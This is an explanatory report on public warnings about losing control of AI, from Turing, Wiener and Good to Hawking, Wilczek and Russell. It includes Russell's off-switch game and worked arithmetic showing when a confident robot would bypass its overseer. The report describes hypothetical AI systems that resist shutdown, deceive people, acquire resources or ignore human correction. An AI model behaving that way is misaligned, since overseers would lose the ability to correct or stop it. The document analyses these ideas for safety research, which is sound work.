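# Warnings by Hawking, Russell, Wilczek, Hinton and Altman About Losing Control of AI

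## Two kinds of danger, and the first warnings

Since 2014, well-known scientists and technology leaders have warned that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control, and have asked governments to regulate and monitor it. Five of the most quoted are Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Frank Wilczek, Geoffrey Hinton and Sam Altman. Some of their warnings concern what people will do with AI, and others concern what AI will do once nobody can stop it, but newspapers tend to name the five together as if they had all made the same prediction.

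The five also spoke from different positions. Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, famous for his work on black holes. Wilczek is a physicist at MIT who shared the 2004 Nobel Prize in Physics. Neither is known to have had a financial stake in AI. Russell is a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who has worked mainly in universities and co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Hinton did much of the early work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for it. He had a financial stake in AI, since Google bought his start-up in 2013 and employed him until 2023. Altman is an entrepreneur who heads OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and his company builds the technology he warns about.

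This report uses three terms to compare the warnings. *Misuse* is harm caused by a person or state directing an AI system to a harmful end. A fraudster who clones a young man's voice and calls his grandmother for bail money is misusing AI, even though the software works correctly. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people cannot reliably correct or stop them. A small example is an email assistant that keeps deleting messages after its owner tells it to stop. *Concentration of power* means that a few people, companies or states gain lasting dominance because they control the strongest AI. This could happen if every bank, hospital and newsroom in a country rented its AI from one supplier, which could then dictate terms to all of them.

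*Superintelligence* is AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. An *intelligence explosion* is the rapid progress that follows when AI systems design better AI systems. *Alignment* means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. The word "goals" is the awkward part of that definition. As Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, point out, scientists still largely do not know what coherent goals today's systems have, if any, so most alignment research works on behaviour alone. (Russell sat on that document's steering committee.)

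A *subgoal* is an aim a system adopts because it helps to reach the goal it was given, and much of the argument about loss of control depends on this idea. Suppose a system has to run a calculation that takes a week. It cannot finish if someone cuts the power partway through, so staying switched on helps it complete the task, whatever the calculation is for. This is true even if nobody programmed the system to fear death or to be hostile to people.

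Experts often define loss of control more narrowly than the definition above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The email assistant would not qualify, because its owner can stop it by shutting the laptop. The broader definition suits public warnings better, because the speakers seldom say how permanent a disaster they mean.

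### Sorting a warning

Most warnings can be sorted with one question: would the harm still occur if everyone using the system meant well?

A terrorist who designs a pathogen with the help of AI is misusing it, however capable the AI is, because the harm depends on the terrorist's intention. A system that resists being switched off is a case of loss of control, because it is dangerous even when its operators are decent people with a worthy task. Ordinary accidents also happen despite good intentions, but they can be stopped. If a chatbot gives a well-meaning nurse the wrong dose, it has malfunctioned, but the hospital can stop using it. A case counts as loss of control only if the people in charge cannot reliably correct or stop the system.

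The distinction matters because the two dangers need different remedies. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, for example, would do nothing about a system that resists shutdown. Bengio and colleagues recommend such screening against the pathogen, along with filtering weapons knowledge out of training data. Against a system that undermines its operators, they recommend other measures, such as tests that still work when a model can tell it is being tested.

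The third case, an autonomous weapon that misreads a threat, belongs in both classes. If the weapon takes a civilian aircraft for an incoming missile and fires before any officer can intervene, that is loss of control, because nobody wanted the shot and nobody could stop it. But the harm also comes from the purpose people gave the system, because a state built a machine to kill people and let it decide when to fire. With better sensors, the weapon would still kill accurately for any owner, including an aggressor, and even in the hands of the most scrupulous army it might still misread the radar. So a mention of autonomous weapons doesn't show which danger a speaker has in mind unless he also says what he thinks would go wrong with them.

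Some other cases also don't fit neatly into either kind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that someone might deliberately instruct a system to undermine human control. If they do so out of malice, misuse leads to loss of control. But the report also mentions people who might lift the restrictions on an AI system for what they consider ethical reasons, having grown attached to it. Bengio and colleagues add a slow route, in which AI systems gradually gain economic, cultural and governmental influence. This could happen even if everyone meant well and no system ever disobeyed.

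Concentration of power should be treated as a separate danger because good intentions don't remove it. A well-meaning company could still gain a dominance that no one can undo, and its leaders will eventually be replaced. Standard lists of AI risks cover this danger unevenly. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the 2026 safety report has three classes of risk: malicious use, malfunctions (which include loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs and human autonomy. None of the three is named for concentration of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, an essay from the research group Forethought, does list AI-enabled autocracies as one of several challenges that call for preparation beyond aligning AI systems.

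### Turing, Wiener and Good

Both fears are older than the AI systems that now prompt them. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who laid the theoretical foundations of the computer, stated one of them bluntly in a talk of about 1951 called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He assumed for the sake of argument that thinking machines are possible. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He concluded that at some stage we would have to "expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*, Samuel Butler's satirical novel of 1872.

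In a BBC broadcast of May 1951, Turing also said that even if people kept the machines subservient by cutting the power at strategic moments, the species would feel "greatly humbled". He called the danger "remote but not astronomically remote" and expected it within a thousand years, if it came at all. Some historians read the prediction as a joke, others as a satire of intellectuals who feared for their jobs. Taken at face value, it is a prediction of loss of control, since it doesn't involve anyone using the machines to do harm. Turing gave reasons why machines would become cleverer than people, but he didn't explain why cleverer machines would end up in charge.

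Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician and the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), came closer to giving a reason, though he began with the other danger. He published *The Human Use of Human Beings* in 1950 and revised it in 1954. In the revised text he discusses a newspaper review by a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, who had imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would predict human behaviour and let the state outplay everyone else. Wiener thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use such machines to tighten their control over everybody else, which we would now call concentration of power. He was not afraid that the machine would take over by itself, since it was "far too crude and imperfect". A page later, in his best-known line on the subject, he writes that a machine is dangerous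 to society only through "what man makes of it".

Wiener feared losing control of machines as well as their misuse. Three pages later in the same chapter, he divided decision-making machines into two types and compared each to an old story. A machine that cannot learn is like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's tale, which grants a father's wish for money through compensation for his son's death. It follows its instructions literally. A machine that can learn is like the genie in the bottle, and nothing obliges it to decide as people would have, or in a way they can accept. Wiener's calm about the governing machine applied only to the machines of his day, whose weakness, he wrote, "saves us so far" from their dominance.

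In a lecture given in December 1959 and printed the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) reported that after ten to twenty hours of play, learning programs for checkers could beat the people who had programmed them. He argued that a machine may act so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after it has done it, like a driver who brakes too late to avoid a wall. An off switch does not solve this, because the operator also has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because he has lost all sense of where his limbs are.

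People now remember the article for the conclusion he drew from this, that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one we actually want and not a "colorful imitation" of it. His example was a bottle factory set to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt with six months of unsaleable bottles. A machine with no ambition of its own can do harm this way if its instructions differ slightly from what its owner wanted and it works fast enough to carry them out before anyone notices. Turing's talk did not describe this mechanism.

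His other example was war. Nobody can train a learning machine on real nuclear wars, so its builders would have to use war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may sacrifice national survival to win "on points". As with the misreading weapon, but on a larger scale, the state would arm itself on purpose and get a result it never wanted.

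Irving John Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing during the Second World War, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) held that a good enough machine could start designing a better one, and an "explosion" would then follow. He thought it would depend on the machines whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings".

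The famous version came six years later. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." He meant a machine that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He argued that since designing machines is one such activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

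Under that condition, people would have to ask the machine how to control it, and they could trust its answer only if it were already docile. Good named no way to check whether it was. Later in life, he gave up his optimism. The writer James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, describes a biographical note that Good prepared for an award in 1998. In it, Good suspected that "survival" in his opening sentence should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to prevent a takeover by machines.

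### How quotations go wrong

Barrat found that most writers on the subject leave out Good's condition about docility. One online collection of quotations from Good ends the sentence at "need ever make", with a full stop and no sign of a cut. Without the condition, a guarded statement becomes a cheerful one. The headline over Barrat's own piece distorts the sentence in the opposite direction. Its phrase "the last thing we ever invent" sounds as if humanity will not survive the invention, whereas Good meant that people would not need to invent anything more because the machine would do it for them.

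Wiener has also been quoted selectively. *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, an essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker, appears in an anthology that takes Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* as its starting point. The introductory note to the essay quotes only the line about "what man makes of it", as a reassurance. Pinker thinks fears of runaway AI are misplaced, but he is fairer to Wiener and quotes the warning about the genie too. The note also leaves out the end of the sentence it quotes, where Wiener says he is "underlining the warning of Samuel Butler", in whose novel machines conquer mankind by using people as their organs. Wiener did add that one should not take Butler's foresight too seriously.

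Another error is to credit a joint text to one person. Hawking, Russell and Wilczek wrote a newspaper article in 2014 with the physicist Max Tegmark, and many people have since quoted it as Hawking's alone, presumably because he was the most famous of the four. A signature on an open letter is even weaker evidence of someone's views, since it shows only that the signer accepted wording that somebody else may have drafted. Original texts and full transcripts are therefore better evidence than headlines or pages of quotations. The date matters too, because people's views can change, as Good's did between 1965 and 1998.

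## Hawking and Wilczek: armed machines and uncontrollable machines

The 2014 article by Hawking, Russell, Wilczek and Max Tegmark was a campaign piece, and Wilczek came up with the idea. Tegmark (2017) recounts its origin in *Life 3.0*. He and four others were setting up the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tries to keep powerful technologies from causing catastrophe. On 15 March 2014, about thirty students, professors and other thinkers from the Boston area met at his house and agreed that the institute's first major goal should be to bring AI safety research into the mainstream. Wilczek, Tegmark's colleague at MIT, suggested starting with an opinion piece that would make the issue harder to ignore. Tegmark then invited Hawking and Russell, whom he had not yet met, to join as co-authors.

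*The New York Times* and many other American newspapers rejected the piece. Tegmark posted it in April on his Huffington Post blog under the title *Transcending Complacency on Superintelligent Machines*, and the site's founder, Arianna Huffington, gave it the top spot on the front page. On 1 May *The Independent* in London ran nearly the same text under a new title.

### Who controls it, and whether anyone can

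Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, used a Hollywood film then in cinemas about a superintelligent machine as their starting point. They warned that dismissing such machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They pointed to self-driving cars, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and digital assistants such as Siri, and predicted far greater advances in the coming decades. They wrote that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and that its creation would be the biggest event in human history but might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

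Hawking, Wilczek and their co-authors listed the risks in the order they expected them to arrive. For the near term, they wrote that the world's armed forces were considering autonomous weapons "that can choose and eliminate targets", and added only that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. They didn't explain what would go wrong with such a weapon, so the passage could be about an aggressor with obedient drones or about drones that shoot at the wrong people.

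In the medium term they expected economic upheaval. They thought AI might bring "both great wealth and great dislocation", citing *The Second Machine Age* by Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee. This is neither misuse nor loss of control, because an employer who replaces a hundred clerks with software wishes them no harm and the software works as intended.

Looking further ahead, they argued that machines cleverer than people are possible, because no law of physics forbids an arrangement of particles that computes better than a human brain. Such machines could then repeatedly improve their own design, the process Good called an intelligence explosion. They imagined these machines outsmarting financial markets, out-inventing human researchers, out-manipulating human leaders and developing weapons that people cannot understand.

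Everything on that list would also be useful to a human owner. A hedge fund, for example, would pay a great deal for a machine that outsmarts the markets. The passage becomes a warning about loss of control only in the next sentence, where Hawking and his co-authors wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on "who controls it" and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

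That is nearly the distinction between misuse and loss of control, but it places misuse in the short term and loss of control in the long term, which is doubtful. A weapon that misreads its radar is a near-term machine, and nobody can stop it in time, whoever owns it. Wilczek made a similar case within a year. The long-term argument also has a gap. Physics may allow superhuman machines, and self-improvement might bring them quickly, but neither point is a reason to think that they would act against us. The four authors didn't give such a reason, and neither had Turing in 1951.

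Hawking, Wilczek and their co-authors compared advanced AI to a superior alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. They wrote that people would not just tell the aliens to call on arrival and promise to leave the lights on, yet this is "more or less what is happening with AI". The comparison works as a complaint about lack of preparation, but it assumes too much as an argument about danger, because aliens would arrive with their own purposes, whereas people build AI to serve human purposes.

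After these warnings, the article ends with a modest request. Hawking, Wilczek and their co-authors complained that little serious research on the risks was being done outside four non-profit institutes, and they urged everyone to ask what they could do now. They proposed no regulation and mentioned the campaign for a weapons treaty without joining it. A few days later, the University of Cambridge (2014) accurately described the article as a call for more research.

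The authors had ties to the institutes they praised. Tegmark had co-founded one of the four, and a notice from another, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, introduced Tegmark, Russell and Hawking as its advisers. The author notes in *The Independent* gave their university posts and prizes but not these ties. The omission was minor, but the article was partly an appeal for the authors' own cause, and readers had no way of knowing that.

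Andrew Leonard replied to the warning in *Salon*, and Electronic Design's *Stephen Hawking and coauthors warn of AI danger* quotes him at length. He wrote that runaway AI is one of the oldest plots in science fiction and that the warning was notable only because it came from Hawking. He attributed self-driving cars, Siri and the *Jeopardy!* computer to cheap sensors and fast data-crunching. In his view, the machines were "still just doing what they're told to do", and real machine intelligence was hardly any closer than it had been twenty years earlier.

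Leonard was right about Siri, but the authors had treated such products as early symptoms, so his point does little to weaken their argument. His view that the field had barely moved now looks wrong. Obedience is also less reassuring than he suggested. The machine in Wiener's bottle factory ruins its owner by doing what he told it to do. The writer at Electronic Design similarly worried that a complex enough system with a programmed motive, such as eliminating threats to the airspace over Washington, could produce unpredictable and bad results.

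### How four authors became one

The Independent began its headline with "Stephen Hawking:", as if he had spoken the words that followed, and illustrated the piece with his photograph. A line below credited "a group of leading scientists", but the article named the others only at the foot of the page. The technology site Gizmodo attributed the "worst mistake" line to Hawking alone in its headline, although its text listed all four authors.

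Hawking's own side added to the confusion. A sentence from the end of the article later appeared on Penguin Random House's website, slightly adapted, as praise for Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, credited only to Hawking. It came from the Huffington Post version, which said that all of us, "not only scientists, industrialists and generals", should ask what we can do now. *The Independent* left out the quoted words, as a comparison with the extract in the blog post *We should take Skynet seriously* shows.

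By Tegmark's account, Wilczek had the idea, Tegmark organised the work and Hawking joined by invitation. Tegmark doesn't say who drafted which sentence, so the article is evidence of what Hawking was willing to sign. What Hawking said and wrote alone is a better guide to his own views.

### Hawking on his own

Hawking's most famous sentence on AI comes from a BBC interview in December 2014. He had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. Intel had just built him a new system, with software from the British firm Swiftkey that learned how he thought and suggested the words he might want next.

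Accounts differ on what Hawking was asked. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* says the question was about the revamp of this system. In the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?*, the interviewer says it was about AI and arose from Swiftkey's work. Mark Bishop, an AI researcher who published a reply called *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, thought the question was how far engineers had come towards creating AI. None of the three versions mentions extinction, so Hawking seems to have raised it himself.

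*Artificial intelligence* (Ingham and Mollard, 2014) quotes a fuller version of his answer, carried by the news agency AFP. Hawking began by saying that the primitive forms of AI we already have "have proved very useful". He then introduced his warning that full AI "could spell the end of the human race" with the words "But I think". The BBC's written report quoted the warning without those three words, which made an opinion sound more like a finding. Hawking's reason was that AI would "take off on its own" and redesign itself faster and faster. He said that people, limited by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

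Hawking's answer is a warning about loss of control, because the machine takes off no matter who owns it or how decent they are. The warning is thin, though. Being superseded could mean being killed or merely being outclassed, and Hawking didn't explain how one would lead to the other.

In that interview he also talked about misuse of the internet. He quoted a warning from the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that it was becoming a command centre for terrorists. He said internet companies should do more about this, but the difficulty was to do so "without sacrificing freedom and privacy". He also said he had kept his robotic voice through the upgrade because it had become his trademark and he had heard that children who needed a computer voice wanted one like his.

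The AI researcher Murray Shanahan responded with a short video introduction to the field. Imperial College London's *Professor Murray Shanahan replies to Stephen Hawking* presents him as one of many academics with "a less pessimistic outlook". Shanahan accepted much of what Hawking feared, so the two men were closer than the headline suggests. In the abstract of *Minds Like Ours*, a talk he gave that February, Shanahan (2015) wrote that an AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways that are "hard to predict, and therefore hard to control", especially if it could improve its own design. But he thought people could instead deliberately build an AI with a more human-like mind.

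Other experts were blunter. Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, an AI expert and philosopher in Paris, told AFP that Hawking had no evidence that a technology would develop separately from humans. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist at Brunel University, said that evolution has hard-wired a motive to survive into people, and that such a motive is very difficult to build into a machine.

By October 2015, Hawking had an answer to Tucker's point, which he gave in written replies to questions from Reddit users. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reprints the exchange. The first question came from a teacher who, when students kept bringing up the Terminator, told them that the real danger was ordinary unpredictable software. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented the views of people like him. "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", he wrote. He said a superintelligent AI would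 be extremely good at accomplishing its goals, and people would be in trouble if those goals weren't aligned with theirs. He compared it to someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who floods an anthill without having anything against ants.

Two other users asked whether an AI would have any drive to survive or reproduce, and Hawking sent both the same paragraph, crediting the idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Designers can in principle give an AI any goal, but an extremely intelligent AI would probably develop a drive to survive and acquire resources, because both help with almost any goal. People could then lose resources they need.

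This is the argument from subgoals, and it supplies the reason missing from the 2014 article. It also answers Tucker, since nobody would have to build the motive in. In 2015 the argument was still about imagined machines, and Hawking qualified it with "probably". The anthill comparison is also limited. It shows why an indifferent superior would be dangerous, but not how a machine would gain that position, because the dam builder already has all the power. To explain that step, Hawking relied on the intelligence explosion, which he wrote could end in machines that exceed our intelligence by more than ours exceeds that of snails.

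When one user asked whether he meant current developments or the distant future, he said the distant future. He added that nobody who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in the user's lifetime deserved trust.

Another question was about jobs, and in his answer the harm comes from the machines' owners rather than the machines themselves. He wrote that everyone can live in luxurious leisure if people share the wealth that machines produce, but that most people can end up "miserably poor" if the owners lobby successfully against redistribution. The trend seemed to him to be towards the second outcome. That outcome is close to concentration of power, because a small group owns the machines and uses its influence to keep the proceeds.

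The authorship of the anthill passage is also uncertain. Tegmark's 2017 book has almost the same passage, including the hydroelectric project and the words "too bad for the ants". Both men also advise starting the research now rather than the night before someone switches the machine on. Tegmark may have borrowed from Hawking, or Hawking, who sat on the advisory board of Tegmark's institute, may have borrowed from Tegmark. Either way, the two texts are not independent judgements. Scientific American went further and described Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk as responding to an initiative by Tegmark. That seems too strong for the BBC interview, since the interviewer had his own reason to ask about AI.

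In October 2016 Hawking gave a longer list of dangers in a speech in Cambridge at the opening of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a £10 million research centre run by four universities. The University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* includes a transcript. Hawking repeated that success in creating AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation and could also be the last. He said AI would bring "powerful autonomous weapons, or new ways for the few to oppress the many", along with great disruption to the economy. In the future, he said, it could develop a will of its own "that is in conflict with ours".

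These few sentences cover every kind of danger in the debate. The few using AI to oppress the many would be both concentration of power and misuse. A machine whose will conflicts with ours would be loss of control. The weapons could involve either misuse or loss of control, since Hawking again didn't say what would go wrong with them. His remark about a will of its own is also less clear than his Reddit answers. It may only mean badly aligned goals, but it sounds like the rebellious machine he had told the teacher not to worry about.

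The university's news story, printed above the transcript, quotes the line about weapons and oppression twice but not the one about a machine's will. Readers who stopped before the transcript would have taken the speech for a warning about misuse.

In 2017, when he also spoke of world government as a possible safeguard, Hawking gave an interview that Slashdot reported under a headline about AI replacing humans altogether. He said AI development had to go forward, but with attention to its "very real dangers". Aside from AI, he complained about big corporations' control over information, which he compared to the Soviet press.

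Hawking died in March 2018. His last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out that October, after colleagues and family had completed it. Its chapter on whether AI will outsmart us repeats much of what he had signed or written before, including the anthill, the snails and the sentence about who controls AI, but it is more explicit about weapons. Hawking raises the prospect of misuse by criminals and terrorists who get cheap AI weapons on the black market. He then recalls the Flash Crash of 2010, when automated trading helped to send American share prices plunging within minutes, and asks what a computer-triggered crash would look like in defence. Such a crash would be a loss of control, and it could happen to an army with no wish to attack anyone. He also calls for an end to the arms race in autonomous weapons, which the 2014 article had not done.

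### Wilczek's paranoid armies

Wilczek had centred his warning on weapons three years earlier. In 2015 the website Edge asked a large group of scientists and writers what they thought about machines that think. Wilczek's reply, *Three Observations on Artificial Intelligence* (2015), makes three short points that build on one another.

Wilczek began with what Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, called the "Astonishing Hypothesis", that mind emerges from matter. If that is true, he wrote, then "all intelligence is machine intelligence", and natural and artificial intelligence differ only in how they are made. He admitted that this difference is substantial. A brain runs many noisy neurons at the same time, while most computers run much faster digital units one after another. But he thought the difference was blurring from both ends, and he already felt that his laptop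 was an extension of himself.

He then observed that AI "is not the product of an alien invasion" but is made by a particular human culture and reflects that culture's values. This is slightly at odds with the alien analogy in the article he had signed the year before.

The last point comes from the philosopher David Hume, who held that reason is the slave of the passions, meaning roughly that non-rational motives decide what people reason about and for what purpose. Wilczek thought the same must hold for machines: "Incentives, not abstract logic, drive behavior." On this view, whether a machine is dangerous depends on its motives rather than its intelligence, and those motives come from the people who build it. Wilczek saw the armed forces as a rich and determined builder with a reason to install dangerous motives.

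Wilczek expected armies to want artificial soldiers and drones that are alert to threats and skilled at fighting them. Those are good qualities in a soldier, but if they go "even slightly awry" they "slide into paranoia and aggression". Careless researchers could find that they had made possible "armies of powerful, clever, vicious paranoiacs". He thought this the most plausible way for the incentives of powerful AI to go wrong, because militaries have vast resources, invest heavily in AI and feel compelled to compete with one another. He joked in brackets that, in other words, they anticipate possible threats and prepare to combat them, which suggests that armies already have the temperament he feared in their machines.

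Wilczek didn't explain how alertness turns into paranoia, but one way is easy to imagine. Suppose a navy sets an unmanned ship to treat any unclear radar echo as an attack, because missing a real attack would mean losing the ship. That setting is sensible, but it means the ship will sometimes fire at nothing. If an enemy ship has the same setting, it will treat that shot as an attack.

Both navies in this example could be purely defensive, so the harm doesn't depend on anyone's bad intentions. If the ships fire before an officer can intervene, that is loss of control. But the combative drive is deliberate. Hawking's superintelligence harms people because they are in the way of some other goal, whereas Wilczek's soldier looks for enemies because someone commissioned a machine that would. His case fits the fears of both armed machines and uncontrollable machines, because people choose to build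 the weapon and then the drives they put into it go wrong. It also doesn't need superintelligence, which undermines the timetable in the 2014 article, where who controls AI is the short-term question and whether anyone can control it is a later one.

He didn't discuss the objection that armies have strong reasons to avoid a weapon that starts wars without orders, and might test for this fault. How much that protects anyone depends on how hard armies are competing for speed, since a human check takes time and a rival may skip it.

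At Arizona State University, Wilczek discussed the same worry with a study group of lawyers, scientists, engineers and businesspeople whose theme for the term was predictions of doom. *We are They. They are Us*, an undated blog post from the Sandra Day O'Connor College of Law, reports that he was worried about "malignant AI", above all in military hands, and about private AI armies that might one day take over the world. Unlike a paranoid army, a private army that obeys its owner would be a case of misuse and, if it succeeded, of concentration of power.

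The blog post lists four remedies: international standards for AI, civilian review of military AI programmes, compulsory weaknesses to limit what the systems can do, and an end to secret research. He thought openness was the most promising, because "most people are good" and could keep the few bad ones in check, much as they had in computer security. Openness would help against his paranoid soldiers, because outsiders could inspect the drives an army was building into them. It would help less against a private army, because anyone who wants to raise one can also read the published research.

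Wilczek distinguished between people using AI for their own purposes and AI developing purposes of its own. He thought the second was still relatively far off, and that the thing to fear for now was systems that take humans out of decisions. He called human control "our safety net".

Wilczek also turned the idea into fiction in *Reality Bytes*, a short story that first appeared in *Time* and gives a mock history of three wars between rival AIs. Its narrator calls the old fear that a superintelligence would turn on humanity "off the mark", since people have nothing that such an AI would want. This is the opposite of Hawking's argument about resources. Humans in the story die instead as collateral damage in the AIs' wars.

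The first war starts between the delivery drones of two companies, Amamart and Walazon, and kills 137 people. The owners had built the goal of market dominance so deeply into their drones that they "could not uproot it", so they lost control even though their business had no weapons. In the second war, the great powers rely on robot forces to outthink and outpace one another. Their designers have combined superintelligence with "aggressive paranoia", as in the Edge essay, and a suspicion that someone has tampered with the weather is enough to start the fighting. By the third war, a military AI has fallen in love with a civilian one, and the history is revealed to be adapted from the trailer for a video game of the year 2115. The second war shows that he was still thinking about the idea from the essay, though the story is not a serious forecast.

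The texts that have dates are from 2014 and 2015, and a limited search found no recent statement by Wilczek on losing control of AI. Newspapers that list him today beside Hinton and Altman are citing views he published more than a decade ago, before the systems that Hinton and Altman now discuss existed.

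## Russell: machines that pursue the wrong objective

The 2014 article did not explain why very capable machines might act against the people who built them. Russell's research centres on that question. He published his answer in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book for general readers, and gave US senators a shorter version in July 2023.

Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, explained that AI researchers decided early on that a machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve its objectives. People supply the objective, such as checkmate for a chess program or a destination for a navigation app, and the machine works out how to achieve it. Russell calls this the "standard model" because economics, statistics and control theory take the same approach.

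People cannot write down everything they care about. Russell calls this the King Midas problem, after the king who asked that everything he touched turn to gold. Midas got exactly what he asked for and could no longer eat, because he hadn't thought to make an exception for food. Wiener had made much the same point with his bottle factory.

Russell also explains why someone who notices the mistake may be unable to correct it. His example is a robot whose only task is to fetch coffee. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, quotes his remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The robot therefore has a subgoal of staying switched on, and if it foresees an interruption, it can serve that subgoal by keeping people away from the switch.

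Because its objective is incomplete, people will sooner or later want to interrupt the machine. But any interruption counts as a failure under a fixed objective, so the machine has a reason to prevent it and no reason to avoid causing damage in the process.

A coffee robot could do little to stop people from switching it off, but Russell worries about more intelligent systems. He told the senators that such systems could pre-empt human interference, acquire resources and deceive people "in the service of a given objective". They would not need bodies to do this, because AI systems could already send email, buy services such as DNA synthesis and hire people to do things for them.

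His real-life example was weaker. Social media companies train their recommender systems to maximise clicks, and Russell argued that these systems learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict, which probably makes their views more extreme. He based this on theory and simulations, and complained that the companies' secrecy had prevented large experiments. Even if he is right, the example supports only the first half of his argument. A recommender system may pursue the wrong objective, but it doesn't stop its engineers from changing it. By Russell's own account, these algorithms are very simple and are protected by the large corporations that own them.

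### The off-switch game

Wiener advised making sure that the purpose we put into a machine is the one we really want. Russell doubts that anyone can be sure of that, so he would stop building machines that treat their instructions as complete. The only aim of the machine he proposes is to give people what they want. It starts out uncertain what that is and uses people's behaviour as evidence, including any attempt by its owner to switch it off.

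Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea in a simple game between a human and a robot. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human, announce its plan and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot tries to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what the planned action is worth. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), a later study by other researchers, describes this value as drawn at random by Nature before play begins.

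Suppose the robot is about to throw away a pile of papers on its owner's desk. It estimates a 60% chance that they are rubbish and a 40% chance that they are notes she needs. Throwing them away is worth +10 to her if they are rubbish and −20 if she needs them.

If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it asks and its owner never makes mistakes, she lets it clear the rubbish and stops it from touching the notes, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6. The robot therefore does best by letting her control the off switch, even if nobody has programmed it to be obedient.

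This holds for any numbers. If U is the value of the action, waiting for a faultless human is worth E[max(U, 0)], the average value when she blocks every harmful action. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the best the robot can do alone, and it is strictly more whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this as their first theorem and compare it to the standard result in decision theory that free information never has negative expected value. The proof requires the robot to treat a switch-off as the human's judgement. If switch-offs came at random, they would carry no information, and the robot would gain nothing by waiting for one.

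Real owners make mistakes. If the owner in the example chooses wrongly with probability *e*, whether the papers are rubbish or not, the good case contributes 0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) and the bad case 0.4 × (−20) × *e*, for a total of 6 − 14*e*. If she is wrong 30% of the time, asking her is worth 1.8 and is still the best choice. If she is wrong half the time, asking is worth −1, and the robot should switch itself off instead. Asking is better than switching off as long as she errs less than about 43% of the time, so the overseer can be quite unreliable if the machine is really uncertain.

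With a more confident robot, the same arithmetic looks much less reassuring:

| Robot's probability that the papers are rubbish | Act at once | Switch itself off | Ask an owner who never errs | Ask an owner who errs 30% of the time | Ask an owner who errs 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 1.8 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 | 9 | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7 | 5 |

If the robot is 90% sure that its action is good, it should act without asking an owner who is wrong 30% of the time, because acting is worth 7 and asking is worth only 5.7. If the robot is certain, asking is never better than acting, and it is worse if the owner ever makes mistakes.

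For a robot whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for what it gains by waiting, compared with the better of its other two options:

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty (σ², the variance of its estimate) and with how closely the human's permission follows the true value of the action (π′). The second term is the loss from random interference, which equals the size of the robot's average estimate, |μ|, times the chance that the human overrides its best guess. The robot has a reason to leave its switch alone only while the first term is larger.

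Sometimes a machine ought to ignore a person who tries to switch it off. The paper gives the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. But a machine with too much confidence in its own judgement would make the same calculation about a competent adult and ignore them too.

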